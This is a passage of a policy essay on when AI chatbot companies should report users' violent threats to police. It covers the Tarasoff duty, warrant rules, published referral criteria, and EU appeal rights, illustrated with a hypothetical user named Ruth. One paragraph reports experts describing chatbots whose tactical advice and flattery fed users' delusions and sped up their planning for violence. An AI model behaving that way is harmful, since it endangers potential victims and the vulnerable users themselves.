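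Her parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or under professional standards should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must use reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the circumstances, that might mean warning the intended victim, calling the police or taking other steps.

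American law does not usually require people to protect strangers from someone else's violence, but the court made an exception because of the special relationship between therapist and patient. It acknowledged that therapy depends on confidentiality but wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins."

California's legislature later narrowed the risk of lawsuits. Under a statute first passed in 1985, a therapist can be liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. Therapists can avoid liability by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Other states have their own versions, some of which permit a warning but don't require one.

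Lior proposed in 2026 to adapt the therapist's duty to AI companies. The proposal is attractive because a confidential conversation can already create a legal obligation to a third person, and courts and legislatures have fifty years of experience in limiting that obligation.

A duty adapted from the therapist's would fit Ruth's case better than the Tumbler Ridge case. Ruth told the chatbot she could kill her supervisor and when he would be alone, so he is an identifiable victim. If she had told a therapist in California, the main question would have been whether the threat was serious. From what Mother Jones reported, Van Rootselaar's June conversations concerned a mall, and it would be a stretch to treat everyone who might visit it as an identifiable victim. A duty modeled closely on California's statute could therefore have required a report about Ruth but not about Van Rootselaar. A version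 meant to prevent mass shootings would have to cover threats to the public at large, and would lose the limit to identifiable victims that keeps the therapist's duty manageable.

The law may also prevent a company from warning the person in danger. Poddar's psychologist called the police, but the court still allowed the family's claim to proceed because nobody had warned Tarasoff. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, its emergency exception lets a company disclose the contents of a conversation only to a governmental entity. OpenAI could tell the police about Ruth's threat, but telling her supervisor what she had written could break the law. Unless Congress widened the exception, the company would have to rely on the police to warn him, and in 1969 the police did not warn Tarasoff.

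### Can a company judge danger like a therapist?

An AI company has no clinical relationship with Ruth. A therapist could ask what she meant, watch her face as she answered, and see her again the next week, while the reviewer at OpenAI has only a transcript. The reviewer may never have met a violent patient, and doesn't know whether Ruth has said the same thing about every supervisor she has had. Reviewers of chatbot conversations also have no profession comparable to that of therapists, whose training, licenses and shared standards let a court compare what one therapist did with what a competent colleague would have done.

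Supporters of a duty to report can answer much of the objection that AI companies cannot judge which users are dangerous. The reviewer only has to notice that a threat deserves attention, and people with more training can then assess it. *Tarasoff* required therapists to use the ordinary skill and care of their profession, not to predict violence perfectly. OpenAI already employs mental health and behavioral experts for difficult cases, and it can often read months of conversations, which may reveal more of a person's private thoughts than a therapist hears in an hour a week. A company would also struggle to argue that it can't make this judgment after setting up a team to do so.

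The reply is strongest when a reviewer has read a specific threat and believed it, and weaker when the company only had the words on its servers. A therapist hears everything a patient says in a session, whereas OpenAI serves hundreds of millions of people and no employee reads most of what they write. Holding the company responsible for every threat in its data would require it to search users' conversations for threats as well as warn about the ones it finds. Limiting the duty to threats that employees know about avoids this, but gives a company a reason to have fewer people review flagged conversations. A legislature could address that by setting a minimum standard for review, as Owen and Hayes want a regulator to do.

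The lack of professional standards is harder to answer, because a duty of reasonable care means little until someone defines it. Courts could do so one lawsuit at a time, but they would mostly hear cases in which a company stayed silent and someone died. People whom the police visited by mistake would find it harder to sue, particularly if they never learned who had reported them. Companies would then have good reason to report almost anyone who sounded dangerous, including Ruth. To prevent this, a reporting law would need to penalize careless referrals as well as careless failures to report.

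## The case for confidentiality with a narrow exception

A law that punishes careless referrals has to define how much care a referral requires. People who put confidentiality first want a strict standard, because users tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, and writing down a violent thought is not the same as acting on it.

Ruth did not send her threat to her supervisor or post it for others to read. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, compares the intimate details in chat logs to those people once kept in diaries. Its examples include users who ask how to get abortion pills or escape an abusive relationship. Cheon and colleagues add that modern criminal law does not punish thought alone. They accept that a chat differs from an unspoken thought, because the company stores it, its staff can read it, and someone else's life may depend on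 it. They therefore allow a narrow exception to confidentiality that companies publish in advance.

The comparison with therapy also supports an exception. Altman has suggested that the law might protect conversations with AI as it does those with a therapist. Ryan Calo, co-director of a technology policy group at the University of Washington, replied that this protection would not necessarily apply when harm is pending, according to Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026).

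People who hold this view think the emergency exception in American law is too loose. Christakis (2026) points out in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that lawmakers wrote it for email and messaging, while companies now apply it to chats that are unusually intimate and hard to interpret. The public knows almost nothing about the companies' criteria, the number of referrals or the error rates. OpenAI has since given a count of its referrals, but the count does not show how many were mistaken.

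### Should the police always need a warrant?

EFF says police should need a warrant to get chat logs, which means showing a judge probable cause and describing exactly what they want to search. It argues that the Fourth Amendment already requires this for chatbot prompts, as it does for letters and email. EFF also asks AI companies to fight bulk demands in court, to warn users before complying with a legal demand so that users can contest it, and to publish how many demands they receive.

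EFF makes this argument about government demands, not about reports that a company volunteers. If the same rule applied to those reports, a company could not give the police anything until a judge approved. But the police cannot seek a warrant for a conversation they don't know exists. If Ruth really meant to kill her supervisor and had told only ChatGPT, nobody who could stop her would find out.

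A less strict rule would let the company alert the police but require them to get a warrant for anything more. Cheon and colleagues recommend something similar, in which the company would send only the relevant excerpts and identifying details, and the police would need legal process to get the rest. The police could then learn of Ruth's threat without reading about her health and marriage.

Referrals may already expose more users than warrants do. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 government requests for content and disclosed data from 84 accounts in response. It made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Disclosures in response to content requests would have had to grow nearly fivefold in under a year to match that pace. OpenAI also received ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to only one. It may have had no matching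 data for some of the others, but the figures suggest that it does not simply accept police claims of an emergency. When OpenAI itself decides that there is an emergency, no outsider has to review the decision.

A warrant does not guarantee a narrow search either. Police can seek a "reverse" warrant, which requires a company to identify everyone who typed certain words. The warrant that used the Sherlock Holmes prompt covered only one account, but Pfefferkorn argues that if OpenAI could find one account from a prompt, it could probably list every account that had used that prompt. A list of people who had written about killing a boss would include Ruth and probably some novelists.

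Pfefferkorn sees a precedent in geofence warrants, which ask for every device near a place at a particular time. Once Google began complying with them, they grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply. According to Best Lawyers, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Chatrie* that obtaining such data was a search, but sent the case back to decide whether the warrant was reasonable. It is therefore still uncertain how courts will treat reverse warrants for prompts.

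The constitutional argument may also be weaker for some products. Panelists at the discussion summarized by Perkins Coie warned that a user might have no reasonable expectation of privacy in a chat that passes through outside plug-ins or several AI agents, because many companies may have access to it.

Technology can make confidentiality stricter than any warrant rule. In May 2026 Meta launched a WhatsApp mode in which it can't read users' conversations with its AI. Christakis welcomes this kind of protection, but acknowledges that a company can't step in to prevent harm if it can't see the conversation.

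### Contextual integrity

Cheon and colleagues want a test that allows some referrals without leaving the decision to each company. They start from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004 and developed in a 2010 book. It holds that people always share information in a particular setting, and each setting has norms about where the information may go. A disclosure violates privacy if it breaks those norms, even if the information was never secret. For instance, patients expect their doctor to discuss an illness with a specialist, but not with their employer.

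The theory describes each movement of information by five elements: the sender, the recipient, the person it is about, the kind of information, and the condition under which it moves, such as consent or a promise of confidentiality. If any of these changes, someone has to justify the new movement separately.

Each of the four stages after Ruth's conversation changes at least one element. Detection changes the condition under which the company uses her words, and review adds a human recipient. Referral changes the recipient, the condition and possibly the kind of information, because the police may also get her account details. Later use adds prosecutors and courts as recipients. Her supervisor is also a subject of the conversation, so he has an interest in where it goes.

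Chatbots are too new to have settled norms, so Cheon and colleagues start from the rule that a company may use conversations only to produce answers, unless it can justify another use. They accept scanning and human review to prevent abuse if the company discloses the scope and standards, but demand much more before it tells the police. They acknowledge that their starting rule is a moral choice, not a finding about what users expect. Someone who thinks a credible threat has no claim to privacy would choose a different rule, and the theory alone can't settle that disagreement.

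Cheon and colleagues compare chatbots with three older settings to decide what should justify a referral. People reveal dangerous thoughts to counselors, as they do to chatbots, but counselors have a professional duty of confidentiality. Email providers store private messages, but users address them to another person. Social media companies store and monitor posts, but users write them for others to read. Cheon and colleagues borrow mainly from the rules for counseling and private messages, which limit disclosure much more than the rules for posts do. Their case for a strict test is therefore less persuasive to anyone who sees a chatbot as another online platform that its owner may police.

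### The eight criteria

Cheon and colleagues draw eight criteria from this comparison and classify each as required, presumptive or recommended. A referral that fails a required criterion is unjustified. A company may depart from a presumptive criterion only under a narrow exception that it has already published. Meeting a recommended criterion gives the user more protection, but a referral can be justified without it.

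| Criterion | What it asks | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Severity | Does the conversation involve serious harm to life or physical safety? | Required |
| 2. Imminence | Is the harm about to happen? | Presumptive |
| 3. Identifiable target | Is it clear which person, place or group is at risk? | Presumptive |
| 4. Judgment | Does the decision rest on facts in the conversation? Does a person review it before referral? Has the company published the facts that decide a referral? | Required |
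| 5. Recipient | Does the company send only risks to others to the police, and direct self-harm cases to crisis support? | Recommended |
| 6. Minimal information | Does the company disclose what kinds of information it sends, and send only what is necessary? | Required |
| 7. Later use | Does the state separately control the use of the conversation to punish the user? | Recommended, for the state |
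| 8. Notice | Does the company publish its criteria and procedures? Does it tell the user about the referral once the danger has passed? | Publication required; notice after referral recommended |

The levels partly reflect three sets of American rules on breaking confidentiality to prevent harm: the federal health privacy law HIPAA, the emergency exception for communications providers, and California's rules for psychotherapists. All three allow disclosure only for serious harm and require a good-faith or factual basis, so Cheon and colleagues treat both conditions as required. Only California's rules require an identifiable victim, so that criterion is presumptive.

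But the legal comparison does not determine the level of every criterion, so someone could accept it and still rank the criteria differently. All three sets of rules require imminence in some form, but Cheon and colleagues make it only presumptive, because a strict rule would miss someone who had prepared an attack without setting a date. They also require human review and published deciding facts, which they took from none of the three, because automated systems make mistakes and an arrest is hard to undo.

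The criteria are weakest on telling the user afterward. A company could meet every required criterion and never tell Ruth that it had reported her. Cheon and colleagues explain that none of the three sets of rules requires anyone to volunteer this information, although patients can ask for a list of disclosures under HIPAA. They add that telling a user too early could defeat the purpose of the referral. That risk justifies delaying notice, but not withholding it forever. In their policy recommendations, they go further than the criterion and ask companies to inform users after the danger ends and to record their reasons if they delay or omit the notice.

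### How the criteria apply to particular messages

Cheon and colleagues test the criteria on invented cases. A user who vents anger and writes "I want to kill them", with no sign of a means, a time or any preparation, should not be reported. Fiction and role-play should not be reported either. If the user seems to need help, the company can suggest counseling.

Another user writes that they will harm a specific person tonight with a knife they already have. The company should report this user if a human reviewer reads the surrounding conversation and finds the threat credible. It should send the police only the threat and the information needed to identify the user.

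The hardest case is a user who has bought a gun to carry out an attack but has not chosen a date or place. This case meets neither presumptive criterion. The company may still report the user under the narrow exception if a reviewer reads the rest of the conversation and concludes that the user means to attack and could realistically do it. The exception permits a report but does not require one, so it would not satisfy people who think the company has a duty to report.

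In the last case, a user plans to harm their family and then die by suicide. Cheon and colleagues would assess the danger to the family under the referral criteria and handle the suicide risk through crisis support. Separating the two responses would be difficult, because police who came to protect the family would also encounter a suicidal person.

Ruth's message falls between venting and the threat with a knife. She has an identifiable target and has threatened serious harm, but has mentioned no weapon or date. Unless a reviewer thought an attack was near, the company could report her only under the narrow exception, which depends on concrete means and preparations. Cheon and colleagues count scouting a location as preparation, so a reviewer might be alarmed that she knows when her supervisor locks up alone. But she runs the stockroom, and probably learned his hours by working there. That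 and her request for help with a letter of complaint suggest the criteria would not support a referral. A reviewer who saw only the threat could easily decide to refer her.

### What the companies publish

To see how much of this test companies disclose, Cheon and colleagues examined the 27 public documents they had collected in October 2026. Three evaluators, who also co-wrote the paper, judged each of the six companies on criteria 1 to 6, advance notice, and notice after a referral. They left out later use because the state controls it. All three agreed on 41 of the 48 judgments, and they settled the other seven by two votes to one.

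That is fairly good agreement, but all three evaluators followed the same guidelines, which they had helped to write. They acknowledge that their agreement shows they applied the guidelines consistently, not that the guidelines are sound. They also agreed more easily where companies were silent. They agreed about all six companies on whether the company promises notice after a referral, which none did, but about only three on whether the company limits the information it sends.

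No company published which specific facts, such as a target, a weapon or a time, decide a referral, and none required the target to be identifiable. The companies' silence on whether they notify users after a referral is especially hard to defend, because five of them have published policies of telling users about *government requests* for their data. Google and Meta also promise that if an emergency delays this notice, they will send it once the emergency has passed. They could make the same promise for their own referrals.

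Of the six companies, only OpenAI might limit referrals to imminent risks to life or physical safety, and whether it does depends on which of its documents takes precedence. Its April 2026 safety notice describes referrals for imminent and credible risks to others, but its September 2026 privacy policy also allows it to share data with governments to protect its rights or property, or if it decides that a user has broken its terms.

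The evaluators first gave precedence to the companies' broad sharing provisions. They then adopted a rule that a document specifically about referrals takes precedence, and rejudged seven items, three for OpenAI and four for Microsoft. The new rule made the companies look better and weakened the paper's criticism of them, which makes it less likely that the evaluators changed the rule to get a result they preferred. Cheon and colleagues report both sets of results.

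Their choice is reasonable, since a specific rule often overrides a general one. But the privacy policy is the newer document, and OpenAI has not said which one takes precedence. It could settle this by stating in the privacy policy that referrals follow the safety notice. Until it does, a user who reads only the notice will expect more confidentiality than the company has clearly promised.

### Attackers who give no date

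The main objection to an imminence rule is that it misses real attackers. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI did not alert the police because it had found no credible and imminent plan. When the company reads the conversation, an attacker may not have chosen a date yet, or may not have mentioned it.

Some threat-assessment professionals also question whether a violent conversation is only a thought. Mental health and law enforcement leaders told Mother Jones (2026) that troubled people who use chatbots can go from thinking about violence to acting on it much more easily than those who only browse the web. They described dangerous cases in which a chatbot's tactical advice and flattery had fed people's delusions and sped up their planning. In such cases the conversation may be part of the preparation. But the cases they described ended before any violence, so these accounts cannot show how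 often chatbots have this effect or how many of these people would have attacked.

Cheon and colleagues reply with a narrow exception, under which a company could report a user who has obtained a weapon or scouted a location, even without knowing the date or the target. They accept that suspending the account may not stop such a user, because the plan can continue elsewhere. For less concrete concerns, they prefer measures directed at the user, such as warnings, account restrictions and information about counseling.

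OpenAI's flexible criteria are broader, since they don't require the user to have mentioned a target, means or timing. Cheon and colleagues worry that this leads to reporting people for what they *might* do instead of for plans that their conversations reveal. Their own exception requires concrete evidence of means and preparation, but not a date or a target.

This difference matters most for a user who asks about methods of killing but mentions no weapon. OpenAI's criteria could allow a referral, while the narrow exception probably would not. The exception would have covered the first Tumbler Ridge account only if its conversations showed concrete preparations, and asking about attack scenarios may not count. The exception answers the objection for people who reveal their preparations to the chatbot, but it will miss some who don't.

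Other proposals are also meant to keep referrals narrow. The Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* describes a framework with human-reviewed referrals for credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence. Companies would have discretion over content that is worrying but not clearly illegal, and could use the 988 crisis line in some cases. They would have to publish and follow a policy for escalating threats, but would have no general duty to monitor users.

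Lior supports a duty to warn but wants it to be narrow. VOX-Pol's *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* notes that violent language in conversations with AI often identifies no target, so courts would have to decide when a threat is specific enough. People who disagree about mandatory reporting can still agree that many violent messages should never reach the police.

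### Judicial review before punishment

Suppose OpenAI reports Ruth, and the police find that she has no weapon and no plan. Prosecutors might still charge her for the words themselves, as happened to the woman in Florida. Cheon and colleagues propose that a judge should first review any attempt to punish a user for what they wrote in a referred conversation. The judge could examine whether the referral met the first four criteria, and whether the user had done anything beyond writing, such as preparing an attack.

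Their model is a federal rule that generally bars prosecutors from using addiction treatment records against a patient without the patient's consent or a court order. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because a chatbot company's relationship with its users differs from a clinic's relationship with its patients. Their proposal would still let prosecutors use a conversation like Ruth's under the ordinary rules if it helped to prove another crime.

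Some laws against threats require that the threat reach another person, or at least that another person could see it. Ruth wrote only to a chatbot, although employees could read her message. A court, rather than the review, would have to decide whether that was enough.

People who want earlier reporting have a reason to support this proposal too. A mistaken referral does less harm if it is less likely to end in a conviction, so a company can justify acting on a somewhat weaker warning. But only the state, not a company, can limit what prosecutors do with a conversation. And unless the law required the judge's review before an arrest, Ruth could still spend a night in jail over words that prosecutors could not use to convict her.

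## Rights for the individual user or oversight of the whole system

Even a reviewer who follows Cheon and colleagues' eight criteria can misread a conversation. Suppose OpenAI closes Ruth's account because a reviewer took her outburst for a plan. The law could give Ruth the right to be told what the company did and why, and to have someone reconsider the decision. Or it could have a regulator check how the company handles all such cases and make the company fix the classifier, guidelines or staffing that produced the mistake. European law now does some of both, but it wasn't written with private chatbot conversations in mind.

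### Notice, reasons and appeal in the Digital Services Act

Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies when a hosting service removes a user's content or suspends or closes an account because the user provided something illegal or against its terms. The company must send the user a statement of reasons by the time the restriction takes effect. The statement has to cover:

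- what the company has restricted, and for how long;
- the facts it relied on, including whether it acted on someone's report or found the content itself;
- whether it used automated tools to find the content or to make the decision;
- the law or the term of service that the user broke, and why the company thinks so;
- how the user can challenge the decision.

The reasons must be specific enough for the user to challenge them effectively, so "you violated our policies" would not be enough. A proper statement to Ruth would identify the message about her supervisor, cite the rule against threats, and disclose that a classifier flagged the message. She could then point out that two messages later she asked for a letter of complaint.

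Article 20 adds an internal appeal. An online platform must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and must reverse a wrong decision without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise how complaints are decided, so the company can't leave them entirely to software. The article does not require that someone other than the original decision-maker review the complaint.

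Under Article 21, the user can take the dispute to an outside body that a national regulator has certified as independent. The user pays little or nothing, and the body normally has 90 days to decide. The platform must take part in good faith but doesn't have to follow the decision, and the user can still go to court. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, received nearly 10,000 disputes about social media between November 2024 and August 2025, but only about a third were within its scope.

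Article 17 does not list a report to the police among the restrictions that a hosting service must explain to the user. Article 18 requires hosting services to tell the authorities about suspected threats to life, but it does not require them to tell the user. A European in Ruth's position could therefore receive detailed reasons for the closure of her account without being told why the police came to her door.

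### Which chatbot features the act covers

Article 17 of the *Digital Services Act* applies to all hosting services, but Articles 20 and 21 apply only to online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread users' information to the public. A user's rights therefore depend on how the law classifies the feature they were using.

As with Article 18, it is unclear whether a chatbot is a hosting service under Article 17. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, conclude that ChatGPT hosts its users' prompts but not the model's replies. On that view, the chatbot counts as a hosting service in Ruth's case, because her own words caused the flag.

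A private chat does not spread anything to the public, though. Even a chat shared by link doesn't count as public, according to Lorente and Gardhouse, because other people can't find it by searching within ChatGPT. Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users build with their own instructions and can list in a public catalog, do count in most cases. On this reading, a user can appeal and then go to an outside body if OpenAI removes their public GPT, but a user banned over a private message is entitled to reasons and perhaps nothing more.

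The companies have not settled the question. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists the ChatGPT chat interface among the services it covers, along with search, the GPT catalog, the developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. OpenAI adds that users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20, but doesn't identify them. In its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), Anthropic writes that "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall within the act, but doesn't list them. Web search is probably one, because the report describes blocking web addresses through Anthropic's outside search provider. A banned Claude user in Europe can't tell from the report whether Anthropic thinks it owes them a statement of reasons.

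The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the additional duties apply by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports that ChatGPT's search feature alone had about 185.6 million in the six months to September 30. Anthropic reported that its own figure was well below the threshold in the six months to October 2025.

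OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks its service poses, including those to fundamental rights, minors, public security and users' well-being. It must also undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that most people use ChatGPT to chat, not to search, and that the Commission has left the status of the chat function open. They think OpenAI may have to assess the chat function's risks anyway, because the DSA extends risk assessments to "related systems".

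The designation gives the Commission more oversight of OpenAI, but Ruth has no new way to appeal because Articles 20 and 21 cover platforms and the Commission has called ChatGPT a search engine. If the Commission treats mistaken flags as a risk to fundamental rights, it can press OpenAI to make fewer of them, but it will not reopen her account.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR covers private chats as well as public posts. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human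 intervene.

A permanent ban that cuts someone off from years of work might be significant enough, but a one-day pause probably isn't. It is harder to say how much a person has to do before a decision no longer counts as automated. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement had been little more than symbolic when Uber closed drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Later that year, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it.

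By the same reasoning, if reviewers spent a few seconds on each flag and almost always agreed with the classifier, Ruth could argue that the classifier had banned her. But to prove it, she would need to know how often reviewers disagree with the classifier, and companies don't publish that figure. Article 22 is also unlikely to help someone OpenAI has reported to the police, because the company says trained staff investigate such cases first.

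### The Santa Clara Principles

The Santa Clara Principles, which civil society groups and academics published in 2018 and expanded in 2021, are voluntary standards for companies that moderate content. The best-known principles concern numbers, notice and appeal. Under these, a company should publish how much content it removes and how many accounts it suspends. It should tell each affected user what content broke which rule, how the company found it and how to appeal. Someone who took no part in the original decision should hear the appeal, consider any new information and explain the result.

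Requiring a new decision-maker goes further than Article 20. It would matter to Ruth, because a reviewer who has already read her message as a plan may find it hard to read it any other way. However, the document containing this requirement was written with removed posts and suspended accounts in mind, and it has no procedure for telling users about reports to the police.

### What a banned user can do today

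| | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| How to appeal | Log in with the banned account and fill out a form | Email OpenAI or contact its support service |
| Reasons | No promise of specific reasons | OpenAI "may" send details and reasons |
| Who decides | The Safeguards team | Not stated |
| Deadline for a decision | None stated | None stated |
| User's data | Export, sometimes restricted; the user can also delete the account | Not covered in the appeal instructions |

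Anthropic lists three common grounds for a ban: repeated violations of its usage policy, opening an account from an unsupported location, and breaking its terms of service. A user who knows only that one of these applies will have trouble writing a useful appeal. A user who has only received a warning can contest it by email. The company says replies are taking longer than normal.

OpenAI's promises about appeals vary from page to page. In April 2026 OpenAI wrote that people can appeal and that "we review those appeals to confirm the outcome". A week later, on its page about content moderation, it wrote only that it "may reassess" a decision after an appeal. On the same page, OpenAI warns that misusing the complaints process, for example by sending manifestly unfounded notices, may lead to action. A company needs some defense against people who flood it with complaints, but a user who has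 lost an account without explanation may decide not to complain because of the warning.

OpenAI names an AI chat tool on its help site as the official point of contact for users in the EU, and also gives a phone number. A user who thinks software misread them may therefore have to explain the problem to an AI tool first.

Neither company promises that someone new will review the appeal. At Anthropic, the team that handles appeals also designs the detection systems. It knows best how the classifiers go wrong, but it also has reason to trust them. Limits on exporting data can also hurt an appeal, because Ruth's best evidence is the rest of her conversation. Europeans can request a copy of their data under the GDPR even after a ban, though a company may take a month to reply.

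### Douek's argument for overseeing the system

Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, thinks appeals get too much attention. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), she argues that lawmakers wrongly see a platform as a kind of court that applies rules to one post after another, so they try to improve it by giving each user a better hearing. But a large platform makes millions of decisions, and most of its mistakes start earlier, when someone writes a vague rule, hires too few reviewers who speak a given language, or decides how many harmless posts to remove in order to catch more harmful ones. An appeal can reverse a single result without changing any of those choices.

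Suppose a badly set cutoff causes 10,000 wrongful bans a month, 4% of those users appeal, and reviewers correct 80% of the mistakes they see. Appeals would restore 320 accounts, while a new cutoff that prevented one in ten wrongful bans would spare 1,000 people, most of whom would never have appealed. A 4% appeal rate is plausible. Anthropic received fewer than four appeals for every 100 accounts it banned in the first half of 2026, though many of those accounts may have belonged to spammers with no grounds to appeal.

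Douek also points out that the people who appeal are not a fair sample of the people a company has wronged. Someone with time, good English and a business that depends on the account is more likely to appeal. So she wants regulators to look at how companies organize moderation. Among other things, she proposes that companies separate the staff who enforce the rules from those who look after business and political interests, publish yearly moderation plans and report on whether they followed them, and study complaints as a group to find common causes.

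She was writing about social media, but her argument applies well to chatbot bans, which also number in the millions. It applies less well to police referrals, because OpenAI makes only two or three a day and a company of its size has the resources to review each one almost as carefully as a court would. The obstacle is that the people affected may never learn there was anything to appeal.

### Why companies want discretion

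Companies have their own reason to object to detailed rights and detailed oversight, since both could reveal too much. OpenAI comes closest to making this argument in its April 2026 account of its safety work, which lists "sophisticated attempts to evade safeguards" among its hard cases. If a company disclosed that three questions about weapons in a week would trigger a review, a careful user would stop at two. Explaining individual decisions can reveal the same information, since someone with 50 throwaway accounts could see which messages get each one banned and estimate the limit.

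OpenAI's other reason, which explains its flexible referral criteria, is that fixed rules handle unusual cases badly. A published checklist would make reviewers more consistent, but it could also lead them to pass over a frightening conversation that met too few of the criteria, or to report a novelist whose draft met all of them.

The worry about evasion is a good reason to keep classifier cutoffs secret, but not to refuse Ruth an explanation. An attacker would learn nothing from "we closed your account over your message threatening your supervisor" that isn't already clear from the published ban on threats. A company could give less detail to accounts that look like part of a coordinated operation. It could also let a regulator or an outside auditor examine its cutoffs in confidence.

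Flexibility is harder to dismiss, since a company needs room to judge unusual cases. But a reviewer who departs from the usual criteria can write down why. Other people need that record to tell later whether the exception was wise or just inconsistent.

### OpenAI's promised safety report

OpenAI has offered some oversight voluntarily. On October 30, 2026, it promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. According to Rijo, the report will explain how OpenAI trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to violence and similar problems. It will also include anonymized examples, new safeguards, policy changes and "relevant data".

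OpenAI has promised "to share meaningful findings" but not particular figures, and it will decide which findings are meaningful. Rijo observes that it did not commit to publishing referrals by country, account bans, the number of chats that ChatGPT ends automatically, or error rates for the system that guesses users' ages. Anonymized examples could show how reviewers think, but a company choosing its own examples has little reason to include errors, such as police waking a family by mistake.

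Regular counts are useful even when they are crude. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page reports 146 government requests for content in the first half of 2026, up from 75 in the previous six months, so anyone can see that requests nearly doubled. The page has no such counts for bans, appeals or the company's own referrals.

A standard format doesn't guarantee clear numbers, either. In its EU filing, OpenAI counts some warnings as suspensions, so a reader taking the figures at face value would overestimate how many people lost access. Anthropic complains that the EU's templates don't always suit a service like Claude. Social media companies have been reporting for longer, but their reports have problems too. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) evaluated reports from the eight largest platforms in the EU after the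 format became standard, and describes the harmonization as "disarranged".

### Three decisions under the Mathews test

The three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge* help compare what process Ruth should get if OpenAI suspends her for 24 hours, bans her permanently or reports her to the police. Short suspensions are becoming more likely. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone fixates on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several chats end this way.

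For example, a second reader might cost $10 a case and correct five wrong decisions in every 100. The amounts of harm below are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

| Decision | Harm if it is wrong | Average harm the second reader prevents per case | When to tell the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24-hour suspension | $20 | $1 | Before it starts, or as it starts |
| Permanent ban | $1,000 | $50 | Before it becomes permanent |
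| Police referral | $50,000 | $2,500 | After the danger has passed |

On these figures, a second reader is not worth the cost for the suspension, is worth it for the ban, and is well worth it for the referral. That order would hold even if the amounts were wrong by a factor of three.

For the referral, though, the burden of a second reading also includes the danger to other people during the delay. Suppose the second reading takes half an hour, and count a death as a loss of $10 million. The harm from the delay would then outweigh the benefit of the second reading if more than about one in 4,000 reported users killed someone in that half hour whom an immediate call would have saved. That might be true of people who write that they are on their way with a gun, but it is very unlikely for people who write about something they might do next month. A company could call the police immediately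 about the first group and wait for a second reading for the other.

Another safeguard is to ask Ruth what she meant. Eldridge lost partly because disability decisions relied mostly on written medical reports. The Court contrasted them with the welfare decisions in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which often depended on whether someone was telling the truth. A flagged threat is more like the welfare cases, because the reviewer has to decide what Ruth intended, and she knows that better than anyone. Asking her should therefore remove more errors than having a second stranger read the same text.

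The only useful time to ask a user for an explanation is before a suspension takes effect, since an appeal that takes three days can't restore 24 hours of lost access. A message such as "this looks like a threat, and continuing may pause your account" takes almost no effort to send, and lets a novelist explain or a careless user stop. If the company has to pause the account at once, it can give its reasons in the message announcing the pause.

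A permanent ban leaves more time to hear from the user. The company can block the account immediately, send the user its reasons, allow a week for a reply and then decide whether to make the ban permanent. Schools can do much the same with a dangerous student under *Goss v. Lopez*. A blocked user might open another account in the meantime, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did after her ban, but an immediate permanent ban has the same weakness.

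Warning users before referring them to the police is different because the company can't block harm outside its service if the warning prompts a user to act sooner. Most reported users may be harmless, but the warning would be most useful to the few who are not. Users therefore have to be heard after the referral, and in practice their first chance to respond will often be when police come to their door.

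Telling the user afterward would still help. Ruth could learn which agency has her words, ask it to correct its file, and supply what the company left out. In Brazil, police arrested a farmer after OpenAI passed on conversations in which he allegedly planned to kill his son. His lawyer denies the accusation and, according to Rijo, argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's queries, without ChatGPT's replies. A user who knows what the company sent can raise that objection, and someone who was never charged may have no other way to find out what was sent.

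Notice would also help the company, because a user's reply may be the only way it learns that a referral was mistaken. The company could delay notice during an open investigation, but someone would have to renew the delay at fixed intervals so that it did not become permanent through neglect. These measures would not undo harm that a mistaken referral had already caused, such as a night in a cell for Ruth.

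### Where appeals fail and where audits fail

Appeals can correct only the mistakes that someone notices and contests. When a company wrongly decides not to report a dangerous user, the user is unlikely to complain, and the future victim doesn't know about the decision. The most serious criticism of OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge concerned a decision of this kind. No appeals process would have revealed it, but an outside examiner who read a sample of the cases that reviewers had closed without a referral might have.

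Audits can also show whether appeals work. An individual user who gets a form letter can't tell whether everyone else got one too. KPMG compared the audits that very large platforms have to commission under the Digital Services Act and found that auditors gave the most negative opinions on content moderation duties, with the complaint-handling rules in Article 20 among the worst results.

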